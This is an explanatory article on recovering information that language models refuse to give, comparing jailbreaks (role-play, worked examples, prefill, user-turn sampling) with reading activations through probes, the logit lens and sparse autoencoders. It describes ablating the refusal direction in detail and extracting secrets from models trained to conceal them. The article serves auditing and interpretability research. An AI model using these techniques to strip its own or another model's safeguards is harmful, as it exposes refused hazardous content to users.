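# Recovering refused information from a language model: reading its activations compared with jailbreaking it

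## Refused knowledge and the two ways of reaching it

Companies that build large language models, which are computer programs that continue text, usually train them to refuse certain requests. A chatbot may decline to explain how a poison works, give a private person's address or state the average IQ of a country, though in many such cases it could have answered. Refused information is information that a model demonstrably holds but declines to state when asked directly.

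People who still want that information can try to get it in two ways. They can jailbreak the model, which means giving it an input or a manipulated context that gets it to answer a question it was trained to refuse. Or they can ignore what the model writes and look for the answer in its activations, the numbers it computes while producing its output. The comparison matters to auditors as well as attackers, because an auditor who receives a refusal learns very little about what the model could tell a more persistent user.

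### From text to hidden states to words

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers. At each layer an attention step brings information from earlier tokens into a token's vector, and a small neural network (the MLP, for multilayer perceptron) then processes each vector separately. Both steps add their result to the vector and leave the old contents in the sum. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, write the update from layer l−1 to layer l as:

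a = h(l−1) + Attention(h(l−1))

h(l) = a + MLP(a)

The vector h(l) is the token's hidden state, or activation, at layer l. After the last layer, L, the model multiplies the hidden state by an output matrix U, which gives one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

P(next token) = softmax(Uᵀh(L))

The model picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and starts again. Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, has 40 layers, so a ten-word prompt produces several hundred hidden states. Only the final layer's hidden state at the last position directly determines the distribution for the next token. The others are intermediate results, and they can contain information that never appears in the output.

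### How refusal enters the model

Developers train a model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text and picks up most of its facts. Post-training then turns this base model into an assistant, and refusal comes mostly from this stage. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe how OpenAI trains its models to handle sensitive requests. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of good replies, and reinforcement learning then rewards the replies that graders score well.

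OpenAI trained its older models to either comply or refuse. For GPT-5, it changed the reward to the product of a helpfulness score and a safety score, each between 0 and 1, so that an unsafe reply gets no reward however helpful it is. The model learns to choose among a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. A reply that looks cooperative can therefore leave out refused information.

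A block can also come from outside the model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the two have the same weights (the learned numbers that define a model). Fable, the public version, has additional safeguards that block some work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser safeguards for vetted users. When an external filter blocks an answer, the refusal provides no evidence about the model's hidden states.

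Post-training seems to change little about where a model stores facts. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) used causal tracing to compare base models with their post-trained versions. They ran a model on a false statement, replaced one hidden state with the corresponding one from a matching true statement, and recorded whether the model's answer moved from "false" towards "true". Repeating this for every layer and token produced a map of where the fact affects the answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, the maps before and after post-training correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets. The refusal direction, a pattern in the hidden states that the 2024 experiments below also examine, did differ between the two versions. The experiment used harmless facts about cities, number comparisons and Spanish vocabulary, so the result applies to refused facts only by analogy.

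More direct evidence comes from questions that a model does refuse. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova et al., 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on WMDP, a set of 3,668 four-option questions that test for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The model got each question ten times without the options, to count refusals, and then once as multiple choice. It almost never refused the multiple-choice version, and it answered correctly about as often on questions it had mostly refused without the options as on those it had never refused. The signal for a refusal built up gradually from about layer 11 in the open-ended version but hardly appeared in the multiple-choice version.

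So the model had relevant knowledge about many of the questions it refused. How much it knew is less clear, because recognising the right option among four is easier than producing it unaided. Balepur and colleagues had also found earlier that models can answer some multiple-choice questions from the options alone.

### Generative and representational access

Shrivastava and Holtzman supply the vocabulary for the comparison. Generative access means getting the information in the model's own output. Representational access means getting it from the hidden states, whatever the model writes. Jailbreaks restore generative access, and they come in several kinds:

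- Role-play asks the model to speak as a character who does not observe the usual limits.
- Worked examples put similar questions, already answered, into the prompt ahead of the real one.
- Prefill supplies the first words of the model's reply and lets the model continue from there.
- Automated search has a program try or adjust inputs until one of them gets an answer.

Methods of reading activations differ mainly in what turns the vector into something a person can understand:

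- A linear probe is a simple regression or classifier that predicts a property, such as a number or a yes or no, from a hidden state.
- The logit lens applies the model's own output matrix to a middle layer, which gives word probabilities before the computation is complete.
- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that splits a hidden state into a small number of active features, each of which a person can try to label.
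- An activation oracle is a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about another model's hidden states.

Steering and ablation do not fit neatly into either list. Steering adds a vector to the hidden states while the model runs, and ablation removes one. Both are white-box methods because they need access to the model's internals, whereas black-box methods use only inputs and outputs. But the model still writes the answer as text, so both methods give generative access and carry the same risk as any jailbreak that the text is fluent and wrong.

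### The early evidence

The best-known result of this kind dates from 2024. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. For each model they averaged the hidden states over a set of harmful instructions, did the same for harmless ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. Different layers and token positions give different candidate vectors, and the researchers kept the one that best controlled refusal on a validation set. They named it the refusal direction. Removing it means subtracting from each hidden state x its component along the direction, where r is the direction scaled to length one:

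x′ = x − (r · x) r

The models mostly stopped refusing a test set of 100 harmful instructions when the researchers removed the direction. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests too, including one about the health benefits of yoga. Permanently editing the weights has the same effect as removing the direction at run time, and the researchers estimated that the computing would cost under $5 for a 70-billion-parameter model.

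The edit did little damage to the models' other abilities. In the largest model from each of the five families, scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed by between −1.4 and +0.1 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in all five. Arditi and colleagues note that its questions are close to topics that models refuse, which may explain the drop. The edit's success varied by model and, for Llama 2 7B, depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. On a standard set of 159 harmful requests, the edited Llama 2 7B complied with 79.9 percent without its default system prompt and 22.6 percent with it.

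This is good evidence that refusal is largely separable from the ability to respond. The method uses harmful instructions but no examples of harmful answers, so any correct content an edited model produces must have been in the model already. It is weaker evidence about how much correct content the model contains. The researchers scored each reply by whether it contained a stock refusal phrase and whether a classifier judged it unsafe, and a confident but wrong answer passes both tests.

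In the same year, Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (*Who's asking?*) looked for harmful content in the earlier layers of the chat version of Llama 2 13B. They gave the model 100 harmful requests, which another model had reworded to look less blatant, and passed the hidden state of an earlier layer to the final layer, skipping those in between. The response rate rose from 39 to 56 percent. They concluded that harmful information often persists in early layers while safeguards act in later ones.

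The experiment is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it appears from the headline figures. The early layer supplied only the first token of each reply, and the model generated the rest as usual, so the method resembles a prefill as much as a reading of hidden states. The 56 percent figure counts a request as answered if any layer tried after layer 13 gave a response. The best single layer reached 40 percent, one point above the baseline. A "response" meant that the model began to answer or indicated that it was willing to, and the experiment did not check whether the answers were correct.

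### More structure than one direction

*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarizes two results from 2025 that complicate the picture of refusal as a single direction. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions, which they call concept cones, in which each direction can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that models encode a request's harmfulness separately from the decision to refuse it, so a jailbroken model may still represent the request as harmful while complying with it.

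In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities, in three models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma 2 9B, where they report the comparison in most detail, the typical cosine similarity between two directions was 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means identical and 0 unrelated). Yet adding any of the directions raised refusal in much the same way, and the choice of direction mainly affected how the refusal was worded.

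Removing directions had less uniform effects. On a mixed pool of harmful prompts that the models had refused, removing the direction for one category usually undid less than a quarter of the refusals. Removing a direction built from all 11 categories undid 87 percent in Qwen, 70 percent in Llama 3 and 81 percent in Gemma 2. This fits Joad and colleagues' account, in which all refusals share a core with more specialised features around it, so the success of an ablation depends heavily on which examples were used to build the direction.

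Some of this geometry may be a by-product of repetitive training data. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) examined OLMo 2 1B, a small open model. If every refusal in the training set opens with the same token, each example pushes the hidden states towards that token's output vector, so the pushes line up. Labunets measures their spread by the stable rank, which is roughly the number of directions that carry substantial weight. For the target tokens, the stable rank equals 1 divided by the share of the most common opening, so identical openings give 1 and four equally common openings give 4. In fine-tuning experiments, more varied openings went with a higher stable rank and with refusals that were harder to remove by erasing one vector. It is unclear whether this holds in much larger models.

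The main complication in recovering refused information is that a model may refuse because it does not know the answer. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared refusals from ignorance with safety refusals, using 213 sets of four matched prompts: one about something fictional or unknowable, one asking for something sensitive, and an answerable counterpart to each. In six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike, and features specific to each kind emerged mainly in later layers. A classifier trained on safety refusals also recognised refusals from ignorance with 80 to 86 percent accuracy, but the reverse transfer reached only 58 to 63 percent. Suppressing what the two kinds share could therefore stop a model from admitting ignorance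 as well as from refusing on policy grounds, and a model that can no longer say it does not know is likely to invent an answer.

### What counts as recovery

Recovery by either route therefore requires a specific output that comes from the model's own knowledge and that someone can check, not just a reply without a refusal.

The information must come from the model under study. A prompt with worked examples may give part of the answer away. Hidden states also encode the text the model has just read, so a method that only reconstructs that text (text inversion) can be mistaken for one that reads the model's knowledge. An activation oracle is itself a language model and may answer from its own knowledge instead. Even a linear probe can learn a pattern from its training labels that the model never uses, though Shrivastava and Holtzman argue that the probe's simplicity makes this less likely.

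Specificity rules out results such as "the model represents this request as dangerous", which describes the request but contains none of the refused answer. It also rules out expressions of willingness to answer, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues counted as successes because they were measuring refusal.

Experiments differ in what they can check a recovered answer against. WMDP has an answer key. Researchers who train a model to keep a particular secret know the secret. A developer may be able to consult a version of the model without safeguards, such as the "helpful-only" version that Anthropic describes, to see what the model would say, true or false. Shrivastava and Holtzman had none of these for attributes such as the average IQ of an occupation, many of which are ill-defined. They used the jailbroken replies as labels for their probes, and they warn that a model may partly be making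 up its answer in response to the particular jailbreak. When a probe and a jailbreak agree under those conditions, they have reached the same content, which may still be false.

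## Numerical answers predicted from hidden states

The most direct comparison of the two methods uses questions whose answers are numbers. Shrivastava and Holtzman jailbroke three open chat models to get numerical answers to questions the models tend to refuse. For many of the questions, a linear probe could predict those answers from hidden states that the models computed while reading a harmless sentence.

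### Questions and labels

The three models were Google's gemma-2-9b-it and gemma-2-2b-it, with about 9 and 2 billion parameters, and Yi-6B-Chat, a 6-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company 01.AI. The questions covered 222 countries and territories, 939 occupations from a US Department of Labor database, 2,282 national leaders who held power between 1989 and 2023, and 1,000 invented names. For each type of entity, the researchers asked for 11 to 14 numerical attributes, such as the average IQ of an occupation or the number of hours a politician sleeps.

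They chose questions that might provoke a refusal, either because the answer could be harmful or because it is uncertain. The average refusal rate was 63 percent, but it varied greatly between attributes and models. These are some of the rates for occupations:

| Attribute | gemma-2-9b-it | gemma-2-2b-it | Yi-6B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substance abuse rate | 100% | 99.9% | 26.0% |
| Average IQ | 80.2% | 84.1% | 22.4% |
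| Percentage of women | 10.3% | 100% | 6.7% |
| Yearly income | 0% | 100% | 93.0% |

A good prediction of yearly income in gemma-2-9b-it therefore reveals nothing that the model withholds.

The labels, or the answers the probe had to predict, came from two kinds of jailbreak. One put five worked examples before the question, with invented entities and random numbers as answers, and it got a reply every time. The other was a role-play, which succeeded on 81 percent of refused questions on average but sometimes failed completely. For example, it got no answers from gemma-2-2b-it about the average IQ of countries. The researchers dropped the failures, so some probes had few or no role-play labels to learn from.

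The random numbers in the worked examples may have pulled the models' answers up or down. A shift that affects every entity equally would not lower the probe's score, because it leaves the correlation unchanged. But the possible shift makes the labels' absolute values less trustworthy than their order.

### The probe

Shrivastava and Holtzman gave each model the sentence "This document describes [entity]" and recorded the last token's hidden state at every layer. The sentence mentions no attribute, so the probe has to rely on whatever the model computes about an occupation or a country when it isn't asked a question about it.

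For each attribute and layer, they fitted a ridge regression, which is a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. It assigns a weight to each number in the hidden state and predicts the answer as the weighted sum. The formula for the weights is:

ŵ = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹ Aᵀy

- A is a table of hidden states with one row for each of the n entities and one column for each of the d numbers in a hidden state.
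- y is the list of n labels, here the jailbroken answers.
- Aᵀy measures how strongly each column goes together with the labels.
- AᵀA measures how much the columns overlap, and multiplying by the inverse keeps the regression from counting the same information twice.
- λ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty, and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

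These weights minimise the squared prediction error plus the penalty, ‖y − Aw‖² + λ‖w‖². Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives (AᵀA + λI)w = Aᵀy, and solving for w gives the formula.

The penalty is essential because a hidden state has a few thousand numbers and there are only 222 countries. Without it, infinitely many sets of weights would fit the training labels perfectly, and most would predict new countries badly. The researchers chose λ by leave-one-out cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the probe to all but one of the training entries and checks the prediction for the one left out. They then computed the Pearson correlation between predictions and jailbroken answers on a separate set of entities, and reported the correlation for the best layer.

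*Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024) gave some reason to expect a weighted sum to work. It found that models encode properties such as birth years in a few directions of the hidden state, with larger values further along them.

### How well it predicted

Correlations were highest on average for countries, and exceeded 0.8 across models for a country's average IQ. In gemma-2-9b-it, most combinations of entity type and attribute reached about 0.7, and some exceeded 0.9. Correlations were considerably lower in the two smaller models, though many were still around 0.6. Answers from the worked-example jailbreak were generally easier to predict than those from the role-play.

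Suppose a model's jailbroken answers about average IQ have a standard deviation of 10 points. Always guessing the mean would give a typical (root-mean-square) error of 10 points. A probe with correlation r explains a share r² of the variance, which leaves a typical error of 10 × √(1 − r²). At r = 0.8, the probe explains 64 percent of the variance, and the error is 10 × √0.36, or 6 points. The last column below gives the share of pairs that the probe would put in the same order as the jailbroken answers, if both sets of numbers are normally distributed.

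| Correlation | Variance explained | Typical error | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 36% | 8.0 | 70% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 7.1 | 75% |
| 0.8 | 64% | 6.0 | 80% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 4.4 | 86% |

A probe at 0.8 reproduces a model's ranking of countries fairly well, but it poorly predicts the exact number the model would give for one of them. At 0.6, it is only modestly better than guessing the mean.

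Predictions were much weaker for political leaders and invented names. Shrivastava and Holtzman suggest that jailbroken answers may vary too much for one linear pattern to capture, or that the models have no linear representation of these attributes. The weak results for invented names are reassuring, since there is no fact to learn about how much a fictional person can deadlift. Many of the leaders are obscure, so models of this size may contain little information about them.

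Reporting only the best layer inflates the results somewhat, because the maximum of many noisy scores tends to be too high. The inflation is larger when the test set is small. If the test set held a fifth of the countries, about 44, a probe with no predictive power would have an expected correlation of zero, with a standard error of about 0.15, and the best of several dozen layers could reach 0.3 by chance. For occupations, the same calculation gives a standard error of 0.07. Choosing the best layer cannot explain correlations of 0.7 or 0.8, but it makes the weakest results hard to distinguish from chance.

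### Reading an attribute or working it out

A more serious concern is that the probe may be estimating the attribute from other information the model represents. The hidden state for Norway presumably contains information about its region and wealth. If a jailbroken model bases its IQ figure on region and wealth, a weighted sum of the two will predict that figure, even if the model stores no figure for IQ.

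The usual check on probes is a control task, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019. Researchers train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the probe trained on the real labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, calls the difference selectivity and explains that a low value leaves open whether the probe has used spurious features. Shrivastava and Holtzman already get much of the benefit of this check by testing on unseen entities, because a probe cannot predict random labels for occupations that were not in its training set.

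It does not address related attributes. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a model saw a benchmark during training, adds a tougher control, the best classifier that can be built from surface differences between the two sets of items. The equivalent here would be to predict the jailbroken IQ figures from each country's region and income, then measure how much the hidden states improve the prediction. This would not show whether the model's output probabilities would have given the same number.

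Another safeguard is to hold out whole groups of related entities. In *Revealing economic facts*, Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) used ridge probes to estimate economic statistics. They kept all the counties of a US state together, in either the training set or the test set, so the probe could not do well by learning an average for each state. With an ordinary random split, a probe can be trained on Denmark and Sweden and then tested on Norway.

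### Probing the jailbreak prompt itself

Shrivastava and Holtzman also trained probes on hidden states from the jailbreak prompts, which do name the attribute. For the worked-example jailbreak, this raised the correlation by more than 0.1 in all but a few cases. For the role-play, the change ranged from −0.3 to +0.9. The largest increase was in gemma-2-2b-it, for the weight of people in different occupations. The role-play had succeeded on only 22 percent of refused questions about that attribute, so the result may rest on a small sample.

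The paper interprets these gains in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In the results section, it says they may be a sign of confabulation, or invented answers. In the discussion section, it calls the improvement surprisingly small and takes this as a sign that the jailbreaks draw on information that was already there. But an increase from 0.7 to 0.8 raises the explained variance from 49 to 64 percent, which does not seem small.

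The gains are weak evidence for either interpretation, because the jailbreak prompt ends just where the model is about to write the number. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) gave Llama 2 7B sequences of numbers to continue and trained probes, which were small neural networks, on its hidden states at the end of the input. The probes identified the order of magnitude of the next number more than 90 percent of the time, before the model had produced a digit. The same pattern should appear whether the model is about to invent a figure or recall a fact.

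Piskorz and colleagues also found that their probes predicted the mean or median of 100 sampled answers more accurately than the greedy answer, which the model builds by taking the most probable token at each step. The mean squared error was 0.006 for the mean or median and 0.015 for the greedy answer. Shrivastava and Holtzman used greedy answers as labels, so a probe trained on averaged answers may achieve higher correlations than they reported.

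### Probes from the base model

A base model has not learned to refuse, so it can supply labels without a jailbreak. Shrivastava and Holtzman asked the base version of each model the same questions directly and trained probes to predict its answers from its hidden states. They then applied these probes, unchanged, to the hidden states of the chat version and compared the predictions with the chat version's jailbroken answers.

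For many attributes, the transferred probes did about as well as probes trained on the chat model itself. Countries again gave the clearest results. Transfer was often poor for political leaders and invented names, but the original probes had usually been weak for these too. Predictions matched the worked-example answers more reliably than the role-play answers.

This result is the study's best evidence that post-training leaves some refused information in place. A probe is a list of weights, so its predictions would be meaningless if post-training had substantially rearranged the relevant part of the hidden state. The result also agrees with an experiment on harmless facts, in which Du and colleagues copied hidden states from a base model into its post-trained version. The facts almost always transferred, but copying in the other direction often failed. They concluded that post-training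 preserves the base model's representations of knowledge and also develops new ones, which a probe from the base model would presumably miss.

The transferred probe has limited value for someone who only wants the answer, because anyone who can train it has a base model that answers the question in plain text. The probe is more useful to an auditor who wants to know whether the chat version still encodes an association that its developer tried to remove.

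### The test against pairwise comparisons

A model could carry information in its hidden states without ever using it. To look for signs of use, Shrivastava and Holtzman asked the chat models which of two entities had more of a given attribute, such as which of two countries had more income inequality. For each attribute, they sampled 15,000 pairs and converted the choices into one score per entity with a Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from the results of their matches. It assumes that entity i wins against entity j with probability:

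P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

The fitting procedure finds the scores s that make the observed choices most likely. Two entities with equal scores each win half the time, and an entity that leads by one point wins 73 percent of the time. The researchers then compared these scores with the original probes' predictions using Spearman correlation, which compares only rankings. They again reported the correlation for the best layer.

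For occupations in gemma-2-9b-it, the correlation exceeded 0.7 for average IQ and the percentage of women, the two attributes for which transfer from the base model had also worked best. Correlations were higher on average for countries than for occupations, perhaps partly because each country appeared in more comparisons. A set of 15,000 pairs covers 61 percent of all possible pairs of countries, or about 135 comparisons per country, but only 3 percent of the pairs of occupations, or about 32 comparisons per occupation.

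The test has two weaknesses as evidence that the models use the information. First, the models usually refuse such comparisons too, so the researchers had to jailbreak them with a version of the worked examples. The role-play jailbreak did not work on comparisons, and neither jailbreak worked for invented names. Second, the comparison names the attribute, which makes it another jailbroken question on the same subject. This differs from the case the researchers worry about, in which a model gives worse career advice to someone in an occupation that it associates with low IQ.

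A correlation also cannot show that the model relies on the information the probe reads. Testing that requires changing the hidden state. El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) did this in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, using questions such as whether one person was born before another. They found the direction in Llama 3 8B's hidden states that best tracked birth year and pushed the second person's hidden state along it. This flipped the model's yes-or-no answer much more often than a push in a random direction did. The method also worked for years of death, but for latitude the difference was small, and the model was already close to guessing on those questions. All of these questions were about ordinary facts that the model does not refuse to give.

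Similar evidence exists for associations that models tend not to express. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) built a direction for expertise from sentences by self-described experts and novices by subtracting averages, as Arditi and colleagues did for refusal. Hidden states along this direction varied with a user's stated race and gender, but the reading level of the models' replies hardly did. Steering against the direction cut the share of job applicants that Gemma 2 9B would hire from 78 to 53 percent, and the share that Llama 3 8B would hire from 95 to 41 percent. Nobody has reported a comparable intervention on the attributes that Shrivastava and Holtzman studied.

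An auditor can sometimes expose such associations by asking indirect questions, without probing the model's hidden states. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) compared how strongly models stereotype people in different tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, had a stereotype score of 0.16 on a question-answering task and 0.99 on fill-in-the-blank questions.

### Stable beliefs or confabulation

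Shrivastava and Holtzman tentatively conclude that jailbreaks uncover "beliefs" the model already held. They base this mainly on three observations: a neutral sentence is enough to predict many jailbroken answers, probes transfer from the base model, and the predictions agree with pairwise comparisons.

Systematic guessing could also produce all three results. Suppose a model has no stored figure for the average IQ of librarians and, when jailbroken, makes one up from what it associates with librarians, such as education and income. If it does this in the same way for every occupation, its guesses will be predictable from the hidden state. The base model has similar associations and would make similar guesses, and comparisons between occupations would follow the same pattern. The experiments rule out answers that are arbitrary or that depend entirely on the wording of the jailbreak, but they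 do not show whether the model has stored a number or is inventing one in a consistent way.

The role-play results give some reason to doubt that the answers are stable across contexts. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), working mostly with Gemma 3 27B, trained a classifier on the model's hidden states to separate true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. They then applied it over the course of role-play conversations. For questions about the topic of the role-play, such as whether the model is conscious, the classification flipped, so the classifier labeled false answers as true. For general questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum, the classification stayed roughly the same.

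It is unclear which of these cases is closer to a jailbroken question about occupations. The role-play in Shrivastava and Holtzman's study involved an unscrupulous character and had nothing to do with occupations or IQ, which suggests that it would leave the relevant representations intact. But the role-play answers were harder to predict from the neutral sentence than the answers from the worked examples, as one would expect if the character had influenced them. One could test this directly by asking about the same entities under several unrelated jailbreaks and measuring how well the answers agree. Until someone does this, the evidence seems to justify only the conclusion that the models rank countries and occupations fairly consistently on some attributes, and that the exact figures depend on how one asks.

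### Whether a probe can replace the jailbreak

In this experiment, the probe could not have done better than the jailbreak, because its predictions were scored against the jailbroken answers. A researcher also needs those answers, or a base model's, to train the probe, and the worked-example jailbreak would answer the question for every remaining entity too. A probe could save effort where a jailbreak works only on some entities, as the role-play did, if it works on enough of them to train the probe.

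Probes can give more accurate numbers than a model's written answers when they are trained on labels from outside the model. Buckmann and colleagues trained probes on official statistics for regions and on company accounts, then scored both the probes and the models' written answers against the true values. Their main tests used Llama 3 8B. For well-known quantities such as population, the written answers were as good as the probe or better. For obscure ones, such as the share of mortgages in a county that are seriously overdue, the probe was much better, and about 50 labelled examples were enough for it to beat the written answers on nearly every variable. The models had not refused these questions, and part of the probe's advantage comes from using the true labels to fit how it combines information in the hidden states. Still, the result suggests that hidden states can contain a better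 estimate than the one a model writes down, and that a jailbreak would not recover it.

Buckmann and colleagues also partly avoided the need for true labels by training a small neural network on the model's own written answers for the variable of interest, together with true values for other variables. On average, the network's predictions had a rank correlation with the true values 7.2 percentage points higher than that of the written answers, probably because the errors in individual answers partly cancelled out. Jailbroken answers could in principle also serve as noisy labels. Shrivastava and Holtzman could have tested this for attributes with published figures, such as life expectancy and infant mortality.

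Each new question still needs its own labels. When Buckmann and colleagues trained only on other variables, the predictions were usually worse than the model's written answers. Similarly, a probe trained to predict the average IQ of occupations cannot predict their divorce rates. Because a regression outputs a single number, the method also cannot recover an explanation or a sequence of steps, so Shrivastava and Holtzman studied only numerical attributes. A jailbroken model can provide explanations and steps, though its answers may be poor.

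## Models trained to keep a secret

Shrivastava and Holtzman could not check whether a jailbroken answer matched anything the model held before the jailbreak. If researchers train a secret into a model themselves, they can mark every recovered answer as right or wrong. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained such a model in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*. Their Taboo model gives hints about a secret word but refuses to say it, and they found that both black-box and white-box methods could uncover the word.

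The team then added two more kinds of secret-keeping model and tried a wider range of methods on all three. It published this comparison in October 2025, and a later revision overturned one of the main results.

### The three models

| Model | Trained from | Secret | Examples that teach the secret | Examples that teach the model to hide it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | Gemma 2 9B | A word, such as "gold" | 300 | 150 |
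| Secret instruction | Llama 3.3 70B | An encoded instruction in the prompt | 43,092 | 5,000 |
| User gender | Gemma 2 9B | The user is female (or male) | 500 | 225 |

The Taboo model learned from guessing games in which a user asks for clues and makes wrong guesses, and the model replies with hints, such as that the substance does not tarnish and that Olympic athletes compete for it. The secret word never appears, so the model has to infer it from the hints. In the other 150 examples, the user demands the word, and the model declines but offers a clue.

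The second model receives an ordinary request with a short instruction in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. It learned to follow both, for example by answering a question about the first smartphones in the style of a telegram. It also learned to refuse to say what the encoded text means.

The third model has two versions. One answers every question as if the user were a woman, and the other as if the user were a man. When asked how much iron the user needs per day, the female version gives the figure for women, 18 milligrams, and the male version gives the figure for men, 8 milligrams. Both versions decline to answer when users ask about their own gender. Of the 225 examples in the last column, 150 teach this refusal. The other 75 correct a side effect in which the model confused the user's gender with its own.

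The team trained all three models with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original weights unchanged. Training took about ten minutes on one graphics processor for the Taboo model and eight hours on four for the much larger secret instruction model.

The word and the gender are better stand-ins for refused knowledge than the encoded instruction, because they are in the model's weights, as a refused fact would be. The encoded instruction is in the prompt, and anyone can decode Base64 with a free tool. A method that recovers it from hidden states is reading an intermediate step in the model's processing of its input, which is closer to text inversion than to reading what the model knows.

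### How the team scored the methods

A second, smaller language model, the auditor, tried to guess the secret from one prompt, one reply and the output of the method the team was testing. The baseline left out the method's output. The auditor was also given the kind of secret to look for, so for the third model it only had to choose between "male" and "female", and random guessing would be right half the time.

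The team used two sets of questions. Ordinary questions were ones a user might ask anyway, such as a request for a clue or a question about desk posture or why people like music. Direct questions were attempts to make the model state its secret, and some included a claim that the game was over or that the person asking was a developer. Each set yielded 1,000 replies for the Taboo and gender models and 1,600 for the secret instruction model.

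For the word and the gender, the score is the share of trials in which the auditor's single guess was correct. The instruction is harder to guess because it contains several words, so the auditor made five guesses. A version of GPT-4 rated how close each guess was in meaning to the real instruction, and the highest rating was the score.

The auditor could not ask follow-up questions. A person could probably work out the Taboo word by asking for a few more clues, and the researchers acknowledge that this makes it hard to show that these models require special methods.

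### The black-box methods

The auditor's prefill begins the model's reply as if the model had agreed to reveal the secret, and stops just before the secret itself. The model generates each token from all the text so far, including the prefill. Since refusals usually come at the start of a reply, the model is already past the point where it would normally refuse.

Sampling the user's turn uses the same idea on the other side of the conversation. To a language model, a chat is a single stream of text in which markers separate the user's turns from the model's, and the model can continue either one. The method has three steps:

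1. The auditor writes a reply in the model's name that declines to reveal the secret but suggests that the user already knows it.
2. The auditor opens a new user's turn and writes its first few words, such as the start of a guess.
3. The model completes the user's sentence.

The training examples teach the model to keep the secret when it speaks as the assistant, but not when it writes the user's lines.

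The team also put about 8,000 tokens of worked examples before the real question. Each example was a short exchange in which a user confides a secret and the assistant immediately repeats it. The last black-box method, high-temperature sampling, flattens the probabilities over the next token so that less likely words come up more often.

### The white-box methods

Three of the methods turn hidden states from one middle layer into words the auditor can read. The team chose which tokens' hidden states to use based on the secret. It used the markers that open the model's turn for the Taboo model, first-person pronouns in the user's question for the gender model, and the tokens of the encoded text for the secret instruction model.

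The logit lens applies the output matrix U to the hidden state at layer l instead of the last layer:

P(token at layer l) = softmax(Uᵀh(l))

The team gave the auditor a list of the most probable tokens (the top 100 for the Taboo model). In one example, a user asked for a clue, and "gold" ranked first, with translations in several languages further down. "Sorry" ranked second, although the model did not refuse. The lists are noisy, so the auditor has to ignore most of the tokens.

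Token similarity ranks every token in the vocabulary by how similar its embedding is to the hidden state, without converting the hidden state into probabilities. A token's embedding is the vector that represents it when it enters the model.

The third method uses the features of a sparse autoencoder. Many of the features that respond most strongly are of no interest because they respond to nearly everything, such as punctuation. The team therefore ranked features by activation and rarity:

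score(f) = average of a_f(i) over the chosen tokens × log(1 / d_f)

- a_f(i) is the activation of feature f at token i.
- d_f is the feature's density, or the share of tokens in a large body of text on which it is active.

With natural logarithms, a feature active on half of all tokens has a rarity factor of 0.7, and a feature active on one token in 10,000 has a factor of 9.2. The rare feature therefore ranks higher unless the common one is about 13 times as active. The auditor received either written descriptions of the top features or the tokens most similar to each feature's vector. For the Taboo model, the third-ranked description was about valuable materials, particularly gold.

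This method requires a suitable autoencoder that someone has already trained. The team used public autoencoders made for the original models, and the one for Llama 3.3 70B covered only one layer. If an autoencoder has no feature for a word in the secret instruction, that word cannot appear in the results.

The last white-box method adds random noise to the hidden states while the model writes its reply:

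h′(l) = h(l) + ε, where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

Each number in the vector gets its own random shift, and σ sets the typical size of these shifts. The noise is meant to disrupt the concealment before it disrupts the knowledge. As with steering, the answer comes from the model's written output.

### Results on ordinary questions

The logit lens and the autoencoder features raised the auditor's success rate in most settings when the model was answering ordinary questions. To check that the information came from the secret-keeping model, the team took the same kinds of readings from the model before fine-tuning. These did not help and sometimes misled the auditor. The exception was the secret instruction model, because Llama 3.3 70B can decode some Base64 without special training.

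Lists of tokens helped more than descriptions of features. This result may not generalize, because the secrets were mostly single words, and a list of words is better evidence for a word than a phrase about "valuable materials".

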